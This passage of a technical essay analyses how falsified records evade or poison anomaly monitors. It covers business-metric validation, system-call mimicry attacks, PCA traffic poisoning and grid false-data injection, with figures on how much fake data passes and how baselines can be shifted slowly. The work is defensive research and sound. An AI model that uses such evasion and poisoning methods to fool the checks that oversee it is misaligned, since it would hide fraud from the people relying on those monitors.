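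Suppose 100,000 people visit the shop's website each day and 5.00% buy something, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. A manipulator can turn ordinary visits into purchases in the log. The table gives the highest purchase rate that passes for each false-alarm limit and each assumption the engineers make about honest data. It assumes a fixed baseline, although false data can also move a baseline that the monitor relearns.

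| False-alarm limit | Assumption | Band, in standard deviations | Highest rate that passes | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Normal distribution | 2.58 | 5.26% | 5% |
| 1% | None (Chebyshev) | 10 | 6.00% | 20% |
| 0.01% | Normal distribution | 3.89 | 5.39% | 8% |
| 0.01% | None (Chebyshev) | 100 | 15.00% | 200% |

If the data follow a normal distribution, cutting false alarms a hundredfold widens the band by only half. For a company with 200,000 such checks a day, this reduces false alarms from 2,000 a day to 20, while the room for manipulation grows from 5% to 8%. Most companies would accept that trade-off. The steadiness of the data matters more, because the band's width is proportional to the standard deviation. If the purchase rate varied by 0.30 points a day instead of 0.10, the wider band would leave room for a rise of 23%.

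If we assume nothing about the distribution, the stricter limit is useless against fraud because it allows the purchase rate to triple. Real metrics usually lie somewhere between these extremes. New Relic's guide gives the example of a computer system's response times, one of which is about 30 standard deviations from the forecast, and recommends an alarm threshold of 10 to 17 standard deviations for that metric. A purchase rate probably has fewer extreme values than response times, but a band that wide around the shop's rate would still allow a rise of 20–34% without an alarm.

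To add as many false purchases as the band allows, a manipulator must know the forecast, the width of the band and the day's honest figure before the monitor reads the total. With a band of 3.89 standard deviations, someone who knows all three can add about 390 false purchases on an average day. If days vary independently, someone who knows only the band and adds a fixed 100 a day has about a 6% risk of triggering at least one alarm in a month, and adding 200 a day raises the risk to 59%. Keeping the day's figures secret can therefore cut the fraud to perhaps a quarter of its potential size. However, New Relic stores every actual value, forecast and standard deviation in records that users can query, much as Amazon's service does with its forecasts.

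### Checking several metrics and slices

Additional rules can reduce how much manipulation goes undetected, but all the rules have to share one limit on false alarms. If that limit is 0.01% for all the rules together, as in Microsoft's method, two rules are allowed 0.005% each, and each band widens from 3.89 to 4.06 standard deviations.

A second rule is worth adding despite this drawback if it tracks a steadier quantity. Suppose visitors to the shop add goods to the basket 20,000 times a day, and an average of 25% of these additions lead to a purchase, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. This standard deviation is 1.4% of the mean, compared with 2% for the share of visitors who buy, because a newsletter raises both purchases and basket additions. The new rule has a band of 4.06 standard deviations, which limits the manipulator to about 280 false purchases a day instead of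 390.

A manipulator who knows of the new rule may be able to falsify basket additions too. With four invented additions for each invented purchase, the ratio stays at 25%, as it would in honest growth, and the limit is again about 400. A rule on the number of basket additions might not help much, since they would rise by only 8%, and a successful newsletter can cause the same rise.

Slices are subsets of the data, such as countries, that the monitor checks separately. If the shop sells equally in 20 countries, each has 5,000 visits a day. With fewer visits, the purchase rate in one country varies more than the overall rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 points. Twenty country rules and one rule for the total share the 0.01%, so each band extends 4.57 standard deviations on either side. Someone who can falsify data from only one country can now add 73 purchases a day, compared with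 390 under the single rule for the total. Someone with access to all countries can add about 23 in each, or roughly 460 altogether, which is slightly more than before because the band for the total is now wider. Slices therefore work well against a dishonest branch or seller, but poorly against someone who controls the central log.

New Relic evaluates each slice against its own baseline and applies the same threshold setting to all of them, up to 20,000. It doesn't divide a false-alarm limit among the slices, so every band stays narrow. But even if each slice had a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, 20,000 slices would produce about two false alarms per check.

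### Models that check relations between columns

Rules for single columns miss records whose values are plausible separately but contradict each other. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (Dong, Sahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to detect such contradictions. A language model receives the column names, descriptions and 100 sample rows, and lists which columns are related. The network then learns from clean data to reconstruct each row using these relations. A row that it reconstructs badly probably contains an unusual combination of values.

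The researchers tested this by inserting contradictions into hotel bookings and credit-card applications. Some applicants had been employed for longer than they had been alive, and some group bookings included babies but no adults. Deequ and Google's tool missed every batch with such errors, even after the researchers had tuned the rules by hand, while the network classified all batches correctly. GATE caught 64% of the bad hotel batches but flagged nearly all the credit-card batches, clean or not. The comparison is a little unfair to GATE, which relies on the order of days, because the test batches were random samples.

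None of the inserted errors were designed to evade the network, and a manipulator could do so in at least two ways. One is to forge only a few rows. The network marks a row as suspicious if its reconstruction error exceeds that of 95% of the clean rows, and it flags a batch only if more than 6% of the rows are suspicious. About 5% of clean rows will be marked suspicious anyway, so in an average batch a manipulator can forge roughly one row in a hundred, however implausible the values, without triggering an alarm. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook a single error among a few thousand rows.

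The manipulator can also make the forgeries consistent by copying the product, price, country and payment type of a real purchase into each invented one. The invented purchases then have exactly the relations that the network learned from honest data, so the limit of one row in a hundred no longer applies. Only a check on totals or an independent record might still expose the fraud.

Newer systems try to take account of what the data means and how people use it. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) argues that statistical methods often miss errors apparent only from context, even when they check dependencies between columns. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) presents PrismaDV, which analyses the program that will use the data, such as one that calculates a daily sales report. It identifies the columns the program reads and the assumptions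 in its code, including relations between columns, and turns them into rules for Deequ or a similar tool. Its developers tested it with 60 such programs and 125 batches containing artificial errors. The rules protect the report from data that would break it or distort its calculations, but a well-formed false purchase satisfies the program's assumptions, so the report includes it in the day's sales.

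## Host intrusion detection: attacks that imitate recorded behaviour

Computer security researchers encountered the problem of well-formed false records decades ago. Host intrusion detection means monitoring a single computer for signs of a break-in, often by comparing its programs' behaviour with their normal behaviour. Some researchers built such monitors and others tried to evade them, so the field has tested detectors against attacks adapted to them, which was never done for the data validation systems.

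### A record of short sequences

A program must ask the operating system to open a file or send data over a network, and each such request is a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed recognising a program by the order of its system calls, roughly as an immune system recognises the body's own cells. They monitored programs that run with full administrator rights, since these can do the most damage and behave fairly predictably.

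Their detector slides a window along the list of calls and records which call has followed which, and at what distance. Suppose a program normally makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a window of four calls, the detector learns, for example, that "read" can come one place after "open" and "mmap" two or three places after it. If a later run has "open" as its fourth call instead of "mmap", four pairs appear that the detector has never recorded. For $L$ calls and a window that looks $k$ places ahead, the number of pairs to compare is

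$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right),$$

which is 18 here, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They composed 112 messages to cover as many normal uses as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the baseline had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They estimated that the baseline covered about one in two million of the possible patterns. Other programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against sendmail's baseline.

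Successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%, while normal mail produced no mismatches. Separating attacks from harmless errors was harder than separating them from normal mail. A loop of forwarded messages, which is a nuisance but not a break-in, had a rate of 1.8%, six times that of the least visible attack. Forrest and colleagues set no alarm threshold and did not test the detector on a working mail server, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for real use. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from live use as well as from artificial tests (*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, 1998).

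The attacks were also already public, most of them since 1994 or 1995, and the people who wrote them had no reason to avoid a detector that did not yet exist. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that the detector ignored the parameters of each call (such as which file to open), the timing, and everything the program does between calls. They expected it to miss, for example, intruders who log in with someone else's account, because such intruders need not make the monitored programs do anything unusual.

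### Searching for a harmful sequence that looks normal

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked what an attacker could do who knows how the detector works. Let $A$ be the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm, and $M$ the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

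$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset.$$

Wagner and Soto call an attack from this overlap a mimicry attack, because it imitates the behaviour that the detector has learned to accept.

The detector is simple enough that attackers can easily search for attacks it would accept. A detector with a window of six system calls uses only the previous five to judge the next, so a computer can represent everything it accepts as a set of states and permitted transitions. A standard search then either finds a permitted sequence that includes every step of the attack or proves that none exists. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, this took less than a second.

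Attackers can also reach the same goal in many ways. They can insert calls that have no effect on the attack but make the sequence look familiar. Almost any call can serve as padding, because the detectors of the time recorded which calls a program made but not whether they succeeded. $M$ therefore contains a huge number of sequences, and the attacker needs only one that is also in $A$.

Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, a descendant of the detector by Forrest and colleagues. pH also slows a suspicious program by delaying each call by $2^m$ units of time, where $m$ is the number of mismatches in the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches cause a delay of 1,024 units. They trained pH for two days on an FTP server, a program that lets people download files, and confirmed that it detected a publicly available attack on that server.

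Wagner and Soto's first search found no hidden version of this attack, because three of its steps used calls that the server never made in normal operation, and padding could not disguise them. They then changed the attack by hand. The original gave the intruder an interactive command line. The new version instead added a fully privileged account to the computer's password file, which is about as harmful. After a few hours of work with the search program, they had a version with no mismatches. It contained about 135 calls, only eight of which did the harm. Changing the detection threshold would have made no difference, and pH would not have slowed the attack down.

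This is convincing evidence that the overlap can exist, even when the baseline is small, but much weaker evidence of how often real attackers could use it. Wagner and Soto tested one attack on one program with one detector. They checked the sequence against the learned baseline but did not build it into a working attack. They also assumed that an intruder can take control of the server without making any unusual call, which they argue is true of many common security holes, though not all.

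Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, independently reached a similar result by another method. They identified weaknesses in an anomaly detector and altered common attacks to exploit them, so the detector missed the attacks in progress. The length of the window is an obvious potential weakness. If every stretch of six calls in an attack is familiar, a detector with a window of six cannot detect that the whole sequence is new. Tan and Maxion (2002) emphasise that the choice of length has a large effect on the detector's performance.

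### Differences that a detector does not record

These attacks work because a detector judges a summary of the data. Write $x$ for the full record, $\phi(x)$ for the features that the detector computes from it, and $d$ for the rule that decides on an alarm. Then for any two records

$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; d(\phi(x)) = d(\phi(x')).$$

A detector cannot distinguish an honest record from a false one with the same features, no matter what its threshold is or how much history it has learned from. In Wagner and Soto's example, opening a shared program library to read it and opening the password file to change it both count as "open".

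The same thing can happen in a purchase log. Suppose the online shop monitors only the number of purchases per hour and their average value. Between noon and one o'clock it usually has 60 purchases averaging $80, and the monitor accepts 45 to 75 purchases with an average between $70 and $90. The shop pays partner websites $5 for every purchase by a visitor they send, and one partner has found a way to write to the log.

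| Content of the log | Purchases | Average value | Credited to the partner | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hour | 60 | $80 | 6 | $30 |
| 15 invented purchases added | 75 | $80 | 21 | $105 |
| All 54 other purchases credited to the partner | 60 | $80 | 60 | $300 |

Inventing purchases raises the hourly count, so the normal range limits how much fraud is possible. Changing the partner's name on real purchases leaves both monitored numbers unchanged, so the range doesn't limit this fraud, and the partner can claim every sale. Anyone who read the log would find this absurd, but the monitor never uses the column that holds the partner's name.

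The 15 invented purchases match genuine ones in average value but not in number. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* describes the same approach against PAYL, a detector that checks how often each byte value occurs in network data. The attacker adjusts the harmful data until its byte frequencies match the normal profile.

To counter such attacks, Wagner and Soto recommend that detectors also record each call's arguments and whether it failed, and keep the baseline as small and precise as possible. Each step shrinks the set $A$. The shop could likewise monitor each partner's share of sales, and a jump from 10% to 100% would raise an alarm. The partner could respond by registering ten websites under different names and spreading the sales among them. To detect that, the shop would need to know who owns the websites, which the log doesn't record.

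### Richer records and the same attack

Security researchers have since tried much richer records, including provenance graphs. These map what happened on a computer, with programs, files and network connections as points and events such as "read" or "start" as lines between them. In principle, an attack is harder to hide in such a graph, because the graph preserves how one event led to another. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) tested whether mimicry still worked against five detectors that learn from these graphs.

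Researchers modified over 100 attack graphs so that all five detectors they tested judged them normal, without changing the attacks themselves. In one example, a flaw in the Firefox browser lets an intruder start a new program with full rights. The detectors recognise this easily, since browsers don't normally do it. But the intruder can also make the captured program carry out many ordinary browser activities. The harmful events are still in the graph, but most of the graph now looks normal. Combining several detectors did not prevent evasion either.

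Goyal and colleagues trace this to how the detectors compress the graph. A complete graph is too large and too specific to compare with past ones, so each detector cuts it into pieces, summarises the pieces as a list of numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest normal example. StreamSpot, one of the five, replaces the names of files and programs with broad types, so the computer's password file becomes "file". ProvDetector, another, keeps only a fixed number of the rarest paths through the graph. The original record therefore contains the details that distinguish an attack from normal use, but the compression $\phi$ discards many of them before the detector decides. A company that stores every detail of every purchase but monitors daily totals similarly leaves most of those details out of its monitoring.

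More recent work gives little sign that this has changed. *MirGuard* (2025), which proposes a more robust detector, still calls current defences against such manipulation inadequate. It reports that only a few studies have briefly examined the effect of these attacks, and that even fewer have offered a specific defence. Adversarial training (training a model on attacks built to fool it) works poorly here because examples of real attacks are scarce, and it may not help against new ones. *ORTHRUS* (2025) notes that companies remain reluctant to use recent detectors despite their near-perfect reported accuracy. Such accuracy is weak evidence that a detector can resist mimicry unless the test includes attackers who adapt. For example, the detectors that Goyal and colleagues evaded could reliably detect the unmodified Firefox attack.

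### What limits imitation

Imitating recorded behaviour takes work. Wagner and Soto needed about 17 calls for every harmful call, and hours of searching with a tool they had written for the purpose. Goyal and colleagues ran a general-purpose learning program against StreamSpot, the simplest of their targets, and it found no evasions in seven days. Their own methods, which they based on a study of each detector, succeeded.

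The effort of imitating recorded behaviour would hardly stop someone who can write to a business log. An intruder has to run every padding call on the target computer, but a forger can copy a thousand real purchases and change the order numbers with a few lines of code. Effort is a greater obstacle for people who can influence the log only through real events. A partner website without write access would have to place and pay for orders, or at least generate convincing visits, and every false entry would add to the work or expense.

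Imitation may also defeat the purpose of the attack. Wagner and Soto had to give up the interactive command line because the FTP server never did anything similar, and they succeeded only because they could do another kind of harm. An intruder wants to do something on the computer, such as change the password file, and that usually requires system calls. Wagner and Soto mention one exception, a captured program that produces wrong results. A mail program, for example, might change "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the company's chief executive without making an unusual system call. They consider such harm limited, which is reasonable for break-ins. But an attacker who manipulates telemetry wants only a wrong result, and a detector of this type would miss it.

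Whether this limit applies to someone who falsifies business metrics depends on what the monitor records. If the shop pays for the number of purchases and monitors that number, a manipulator who perfectly imitates an honest day gains nothing, and one who departs from it without being detected can gain only as much as the normal range allows. If the shop pays for one quantity and monitors others, as with the partner's commission, the manipulator can perfectly imitate honest data in every monitored feature and still take the money. A company can therefore gain a good deal by directly monitoring every number that determines a payment or reward, separately for each party that benefits.

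An attacker may also need to know the model. Forrest and colleagues hoped that every site would have its own baseline, so that an attack that worked at one would fail at another. Wagner and Soto thought attackers could largely get around this by studying similar computers, since the same software behaves much the same everywhere, but they did not test this. *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on attackers who can't look inside the model, so researchers no longer assume that an attacker needs full knowledge of it to attempt evasion.

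A shop's sales pattern is more individual than the behaviour of a standard FTP server, so an outsider would find it harder to guess. This may make imitation quite difficult for a partner website, as long as the shop doesn't reveal which entries it rejects and why. It hinders employees much less, because an analyst who can open the dashboard can see the history, often the normal range too, and usually knows which columns nobody checks.

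## Network traffic monitoring: shifting the baseline the detector learns

Unlike imitating normal behaviour, baseline poisoning shifts a detector's baseline. A well-documented case concerns backbone networks, which carry internet traffic between cities.

Network operators want early warning of denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a target with traffic until it stops working. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies an attacker who prepares for a flood by sending extra traffic through the network for a week or more, so that the detector later classifies the flood as ordinary traffic.

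### Usual patterns and the remainder

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the main patterns in data with many columns. Here each column is the traffic on one link. Links tend to get busy and quiet together, so a few patterns describe most of the variation. For Abilene, a US research network, four patterns captured most of the variation across 54 links.

The detector splits each new set of measurements, $y(t)$, into two parts:

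$$y(t) = y_n(t) + y_a(t).$$

The usual patterns account for $y_n$, and $y_a$ is the remainder, a form of residual. The detector raises an alarm when the remainder is too large:

$$\lVert y_a(t) \rVert^2 > Q,$$

where the threshold $Q$ depends on the tolerated false-alarm rate.

In a network with only two links, each link normally carries 100 units, and traffic on both rises and falls by the same amount. A busy hour with 110 units on both links fits this shared pattern exactly, so the remainder is zero. If one link carries 130 and the other 100, the pattern accounts for a rise of 15 on each. The remainders are +15 and −15, and their squares add up to 450. This is above the threshold $Q = 300$, so the detector raises an alarm.

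If an attacker sends bursts of traffic over the first link during the week the detector learns from, the detector may learn that the first link normally rises twice as much as the second. The new pattern accounts for rises of 24 and 12, so the same measurements leave a squared remainder of only 180, which is too small to trigger an alarm. Bursts work better than a steady stream because PCA learns from variation around the average.

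### One week of extra traffic

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on 2004 traffic data from the Abilene network, with 2,016 five-minute measurements a week. They chose two consecutive weeks in which the detector performed especially well. They added traffic to the first week's data and trained the detector on it. Then they simulated floods in every five-minute interval of the second week, on each of the network's 144 routes, and counted how many the detector missed.

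The simulated attacker could only add traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues ruled out false reports from the traffic counters because neighbouring sites' reports would contradict them. The telemetry in this experiment is therefore accurate, and comparing it with an independent record of the same traffic would show no discrepancy.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. An attacker who could see the current traffic at the entry point, and added more when it was already high, raised the miss rate to 28% with an average of 10% extra traffic. Adding traffic at random was less effective. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same 10%, and to over 90% with about 30% extra. Nobody has that much knowledge in practice, so the researchers used this case only to find the limits of the method.

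A detector with a 28% miss rate still catches most floods. An attacker can try again in the next interval, as Rubinstein and colleagues point out, although each failed attempt raises an alarm. Poisoning also reduced false alarms, so an operator might notice only that the detector had become quieter. With 20% extra traffic, no threshold made the detector much better than guessing.

Much less extra traffic can also raise the miss rate. In an earlier experiment, described in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) raised it from 4% to about 8% with only 4% extra traffic. Giving the detector more patterns to learn did not protect it.

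### Poisoning over several weeks

A sudden 10% rise may look suspicious, so the "boiling frog" attack starts with a little extra traffic and adds more each week. It is named after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating up. Each week, the detector discards whatever it flagged as anomalous in the previous week's data and relearns its patterns from the rest, so the attacker is also shifting the patterns used to filter the training data.

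When traffic grew by 5% a week, the miss rate rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. With 15% weekly growth, it passed 70% in the same time. An attacker with only one week needed about 18% extra traffic to reach a 50% miss rate. The cleaning helped little because the detector discarded only around 5% of the added traffic when growth was 5% a week or less. At 15% growth it discarded more at first, but the share fell to a similar level after a month.

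These results come from simulated traffic, in which every week follows the same basic pattern. Abilene's real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is an easy case for the detector, so failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. Their argument is fair, but the exact miss rates may not carry over to a real network. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found this type of detector hard to tune even without an attacker, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*.

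Other kinds of detectors have a similar weakness. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) describes limits of anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between computers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a broader overview, notes that changing data gives attackers ample opportunity whenever a system retrains.

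### A more robust detector

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a replacement, called ANTIDOTE. Ordinary PCA measures variation with the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can greatly increase. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is much harder to influence. For values $r_1, \dots, r_T$ it is

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\left(\left|r_i - \text{median}(r)\right|\right).$$

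Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by about 1.48 makes it comparable with the standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. For example, the seven whole numbers from 97 to 103 have a standard deviation of 2.2 and a scaled MAD of 3.0. If someone changes 103 to 163, the standard deviation rises to 24, while the scaled MAD stays at 3.0. An attacker has to control half of the values to move the MAD as far as they like.

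ANTIDOTE searches for the patterns with the greatest variation by this measure. It also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, and assumes that large remainders are more common than under a bell curve, because that assumption fitted the data better.

On unpoisoned data, the original detector and ANTIDOTE performed about equally well. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that 10% extra traffic made the original detector's trade-off between detection and false alarms much worse but changed ANTIDOTE's only slightly. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes. These results are good evidence that robust statistics can undo most of the damage when the attacker adds bursts to otherwise honest data. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) also describes ANTIDOTE as resilient to poisoning. But a manipulator who can change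 every value in the training data is not limited to adding bursts.

### The same attack on a daily count

The online shop with 1,000 purchases a day and a standard deviation of 50 is easier to analyse. Suppose its monitor updates the baseline $b$ each day with the reported count $x$:

$$b(t+1) = (1-a)\,b(t) + a\,x(t).$$

The number $a$ is the weight of the newest day. The monitor raises an alarm if $x$ is more than $k$ standard deviations from $b$. Commercial tools that give recent data more weight use the same principle with different formulas.

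A manipulator who knows the true count can raise it to the upper limit every day. Each report is then $k$ deviations above the baseline, so the baseline rises by $a \cdot k$ deviations a day. With $a = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, that is 0.3 a day, or 9 in 30 days. The next report can then be 12 deviations above the original baseline without triggering an alarm, compared with 3 if the baseline were fixed. For the shop, the limit would be 1,600 purchases instead of 1,150.

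A monitor that compares each day only with the day before has $a = 1$, so a manipulator can raise its baseline by 3 deviations every day. Google's drift check allows a change of one percentage point, so a manipulator who raises the share of purchases by 0.9 points a day can take it from 2% to 29% in 30 days.

These figures assume that the standard deviation stays fixed. Some monitors, including Deequ's OnlineNormal, update it as well. If the shop's monitor updates the variance $s^2$ with the same weight as the baseline, then

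$$s^2(t+1) = (1-a)\,s^2(t) + a\,\big(x(t)-b(t)\big)^2.$$

A report at the upper limit now multiplies the variance by $1 + a(k^2-1)$, which is 1.8. After five such days the normal range is more than four times as wide, and the monitor would accept a count of about 1,800. The monitor raises no alarm, though a person might well notice an 80% rise in under a week. The attack on Abilene also relied on extra variation.

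A longer memory slows the attack. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that stores the average of past data and raises an alarm when a new point is more than a distance $r$ from it. One of their update rules is the same as the shop's, with $a = 1/n$ for a memory of $n$ points. They show that an attacker can easily subvert such a detector, because the false data needed grows only in proportion to how far the average has to move.

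If the detector instead remembers everything with equal weight, the amount grows exponentially. Starting with $n_0$ honest points, an attacker needs about

$$n_0\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

false ones to move the average by $D$ times the distance $r$. To raise the shop's baseline by 9 deviations, $D$ must be 3. After one year of honest data, this would take about 19 years of false reports.

The table compares these baselines. It assumes a fixed standard deviation of 50 and a manipulator who knows each day's honest count.

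| Baseline | Highest count accepted on day 31 | False purchases in the first 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,150 | 4,500 |
| Average of all past days, after one honest year | about 1,160 | about 4,700 |
| Moving, $a = 0.1$ | 1,600 | about 11,000 |
| Previous day only, $a = 1$ | 5,650 | about 70,000 |

### How much of the data the manipulator supplies

So far the manipulator has controlled every report. Kloft and Laskov also examined attackers who supply only a share $\nu$ of the data, and proved that this puts a strict limit on how far they can move the average. A short calculation with their update rule explains the limit. Suppose the average has already moved a distance $D$ away from the honest data. False points, each at the edge of the normal range, pull it further away by $r/n$, while each honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when

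$$\nu r = (1-\nu)D, \quad \text{so} \quad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r.$$

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can therefore move the average by only a ninth of $r$, no matter how long the attack lasts. If $r$ is three standard deviations, that is a third of a standard deviation. An attacker who supplies half of the data can move the average by $r$, and the limit grows without bound as the attacker's share approaches 100%.

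The calculation assumes that the detector learns from all honest points, which Kloft and Laskov call somewhat unrealistic. Once the average has moved, the detector may reject some honest points on the far side of its range and stop learning from them, which weakens the pull back towards the honest average. These rejections are also false alarms, so Kloft and Laskov add a limit on how many an attack may cause. The results of their experiments with real web traffic and attacks closely matched the predicted bounds.

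It therefore matters a lot whose data a company uses to learn a baseline. Suppose the shop has 50 partner websites that send it visitors, and it monitors the share of each partner's visitors who buy something. If every partner has its own baseline, a dishonest partner supplies all the data for its own and can move it without limit. If the shop instead learns one baseline from all 50, weighted equally, that partner supplies only 2% of the data and can hardly move it. The shop can still check each partner separately against the common baseline, but because honest partners differ, the normal range has to be wider. The protection also fails if one person secretly runs half of the websites.

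### Honest growth and dishonest growth

A frozen baseline solves the problem only if honest data never changes. If the shop's daily sales really grow by five purchases each day, or a tenth of a standard deviation, average sales reach the upper limit of the fixed range after 30 days. From then on, the monitor raises a false alarm on more than half of all days.

The moving baseline copes much better. If honest sales grow by $g$ standard deviations a day, the baseline settles $g/a$ deviations behind them. With $g = 0.1$ and $a = 0.1$, it stays one deviation behind, which causes a false alarm roughly every six weeks. If we ignore random daily variation, the monitor tolerates steady growth as long as

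$$\frac{g}{a} < k, \quad \text{or} \quad g < a \cdot k.$$

The limit, $a \cdot k$, is also the fastest rate at which a manipulator can raise the baseline. Any choice of $a$ and $k$ that lets the monitor follow fast honest growth lets a manipulator raise the baseline just as fast. In practice the manipulator has an advantage, because honest sales vary from day to day and will occasionally cross the limit by chance, while a manipulator who sees the honest count can stay exactly at the limit.

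A baseline that averages over a long period adapts slowly to sudden, genuine changes. If sales rise to 1,200 and stay there, the moving baseline with $a = 0.1$ catches up enough within three days to bring the average back into range. With an equal-weight average over the past year, the monitor would raise alarms on most days for about three months. Both figures assume that the monitor includes flagged values when it updates the baseline. If it discards them, as the Abilene detector did, a person may have to correct the baseline by hand.

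Robust estimates do not resolve this conflict. Suppose the shop's monitor uses the median of the past 11 days instead of a moving average. A manipulator who falsifies five of those days cannot push the median outside the range of the unaltered counts. But one who inflates the count every day can raise the median by three deviations in six days, then repeat the process from the higher level. After 30 days the median has risen by 15 deviations, slightly more than an 11-day moving average would have. ANTIDOTE's statistics help when most of the data is unaltered. That assumption is reasonable for bursts on a backbone network but poor for an employee who edits every daily total.

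A long-term reference offers more protection. The shop could keep the moving baseline with $a = 0.1$ and also raise an alarm whenever the count is more than six deviations above last quarter's average. The manipulator then can't report more than 1,300 purchases a day without triggering an alarm, which reduces the false purchases over 30 days from about 11,000 to about 8,200. The improvement is worthwhile, but honest growth of five purchases a day would also reach the limit after about two months, and someone would then have to decide whether to raise it.

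### Deciding when to update

The shop could also keep the baseline fixed until a separate drift detector reports that the data has changed. This avoids constant relearning, but a manipulator can target the drift detector too. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that commonly used methods miss certain patterns of drift. For example, if commissions are higher on Fridays, someone could profit by moving purchases from Monday to Friday within the same week, and a detector that compares only weekly averages would miss the change.

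Drift detectors also need their own security tests, because their security can't be inferred from that of the systems they support. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the detectors that look for changes in the malware. Detecting drift may even help the manipulator if a company responds by automatically retraining on the latest data, since the false reports then become part of the new baseline.

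Someone could instead review each update before it takes effect, but the reviewer needs evidence from outside the data, as with edits to Google's schema. Nelson tested automatic review on SpamBayes, a filter that learns to recognise spam. The attack messages contained huge numbers of ordinary words so that the filter would learn to block legitimate email. When these messages made up 1% of the training data, the most effective version of the attack made the filter misclassify 96% of legitimate messages.

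Nelson's defence trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the results on a set of test messages, and rejects the new message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. It rejected every one of these attack messages. When there was no attack, the defence slightly reduced the share of legitimate email that the filter classified correctly, from 98% to 95%.

The defence did much worse against attackers who wanted to block one particular future email. Even if the attacker knew every word of that email, the defence removed only a quarter of the attack messages, probably because few test messages resembled the target. The defence also needs test messages that someone has already classified correctly. A similar review of the shop's baseline would need a sample of purchases that the shop has confirmed against another source, such as the bank's list of payments.

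## Power-grid readings: false data that passes every consistency check

A second source exposes false data only if the manipulator can't change that source to match the false data. Power-grid engineers can calculate when a manipulator can't do this, because their readings obey known physical equations. A grid operator also receives more readings than it needs, and uses the extra ones to find faulty meters.

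### From readings to an estimate

The meters in a grid measure the power entering or leaving at each bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect) and the power flowing along each line. A program in the control centre uses these readings to estimate the state of the whole network. In the simplest model, the state is one voltage angle per bus, and the differences between the angles determine the power flows. Staff use the estimate to judge, for example, whether the grid could cope if a generator broke down.

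The model is

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $z$ lists the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown state variables and $e$ the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state, and follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. With more readings than unknowns, usually no state fits all the readings exactly. The program therefore picks the state with the smallest squared errors,

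$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more precise meters. The estimated state would produce the readings $H\hat{x}$, and the program raises an alarm if the length, or norm, of the residual exceeds a threshold:

$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau.$$

A common response to an alarm is to discard the reading with the largest residual, adjusted for the meter's precision, and redo the estimate, repeating both steps until the remaining readings pass.

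Suppose three equally precise meters measure the same quantity and read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9. There is one unknown, $H$ is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average, 10.0. The residuals are 0, 0.1 and −0.1, so their norm is $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of about 0.30.

| Falsification | Readings | Estimate | Residual norm | Alarm |
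|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.14 | No |
| Add 1 to the first meter | 11.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.3 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Add 1 to the second and third | 10.0, 11.1, 10.9 | 10.7 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Add 1 to all three | 11.0, 11.1, 10.9 | 11.0 | 0.14 | No |

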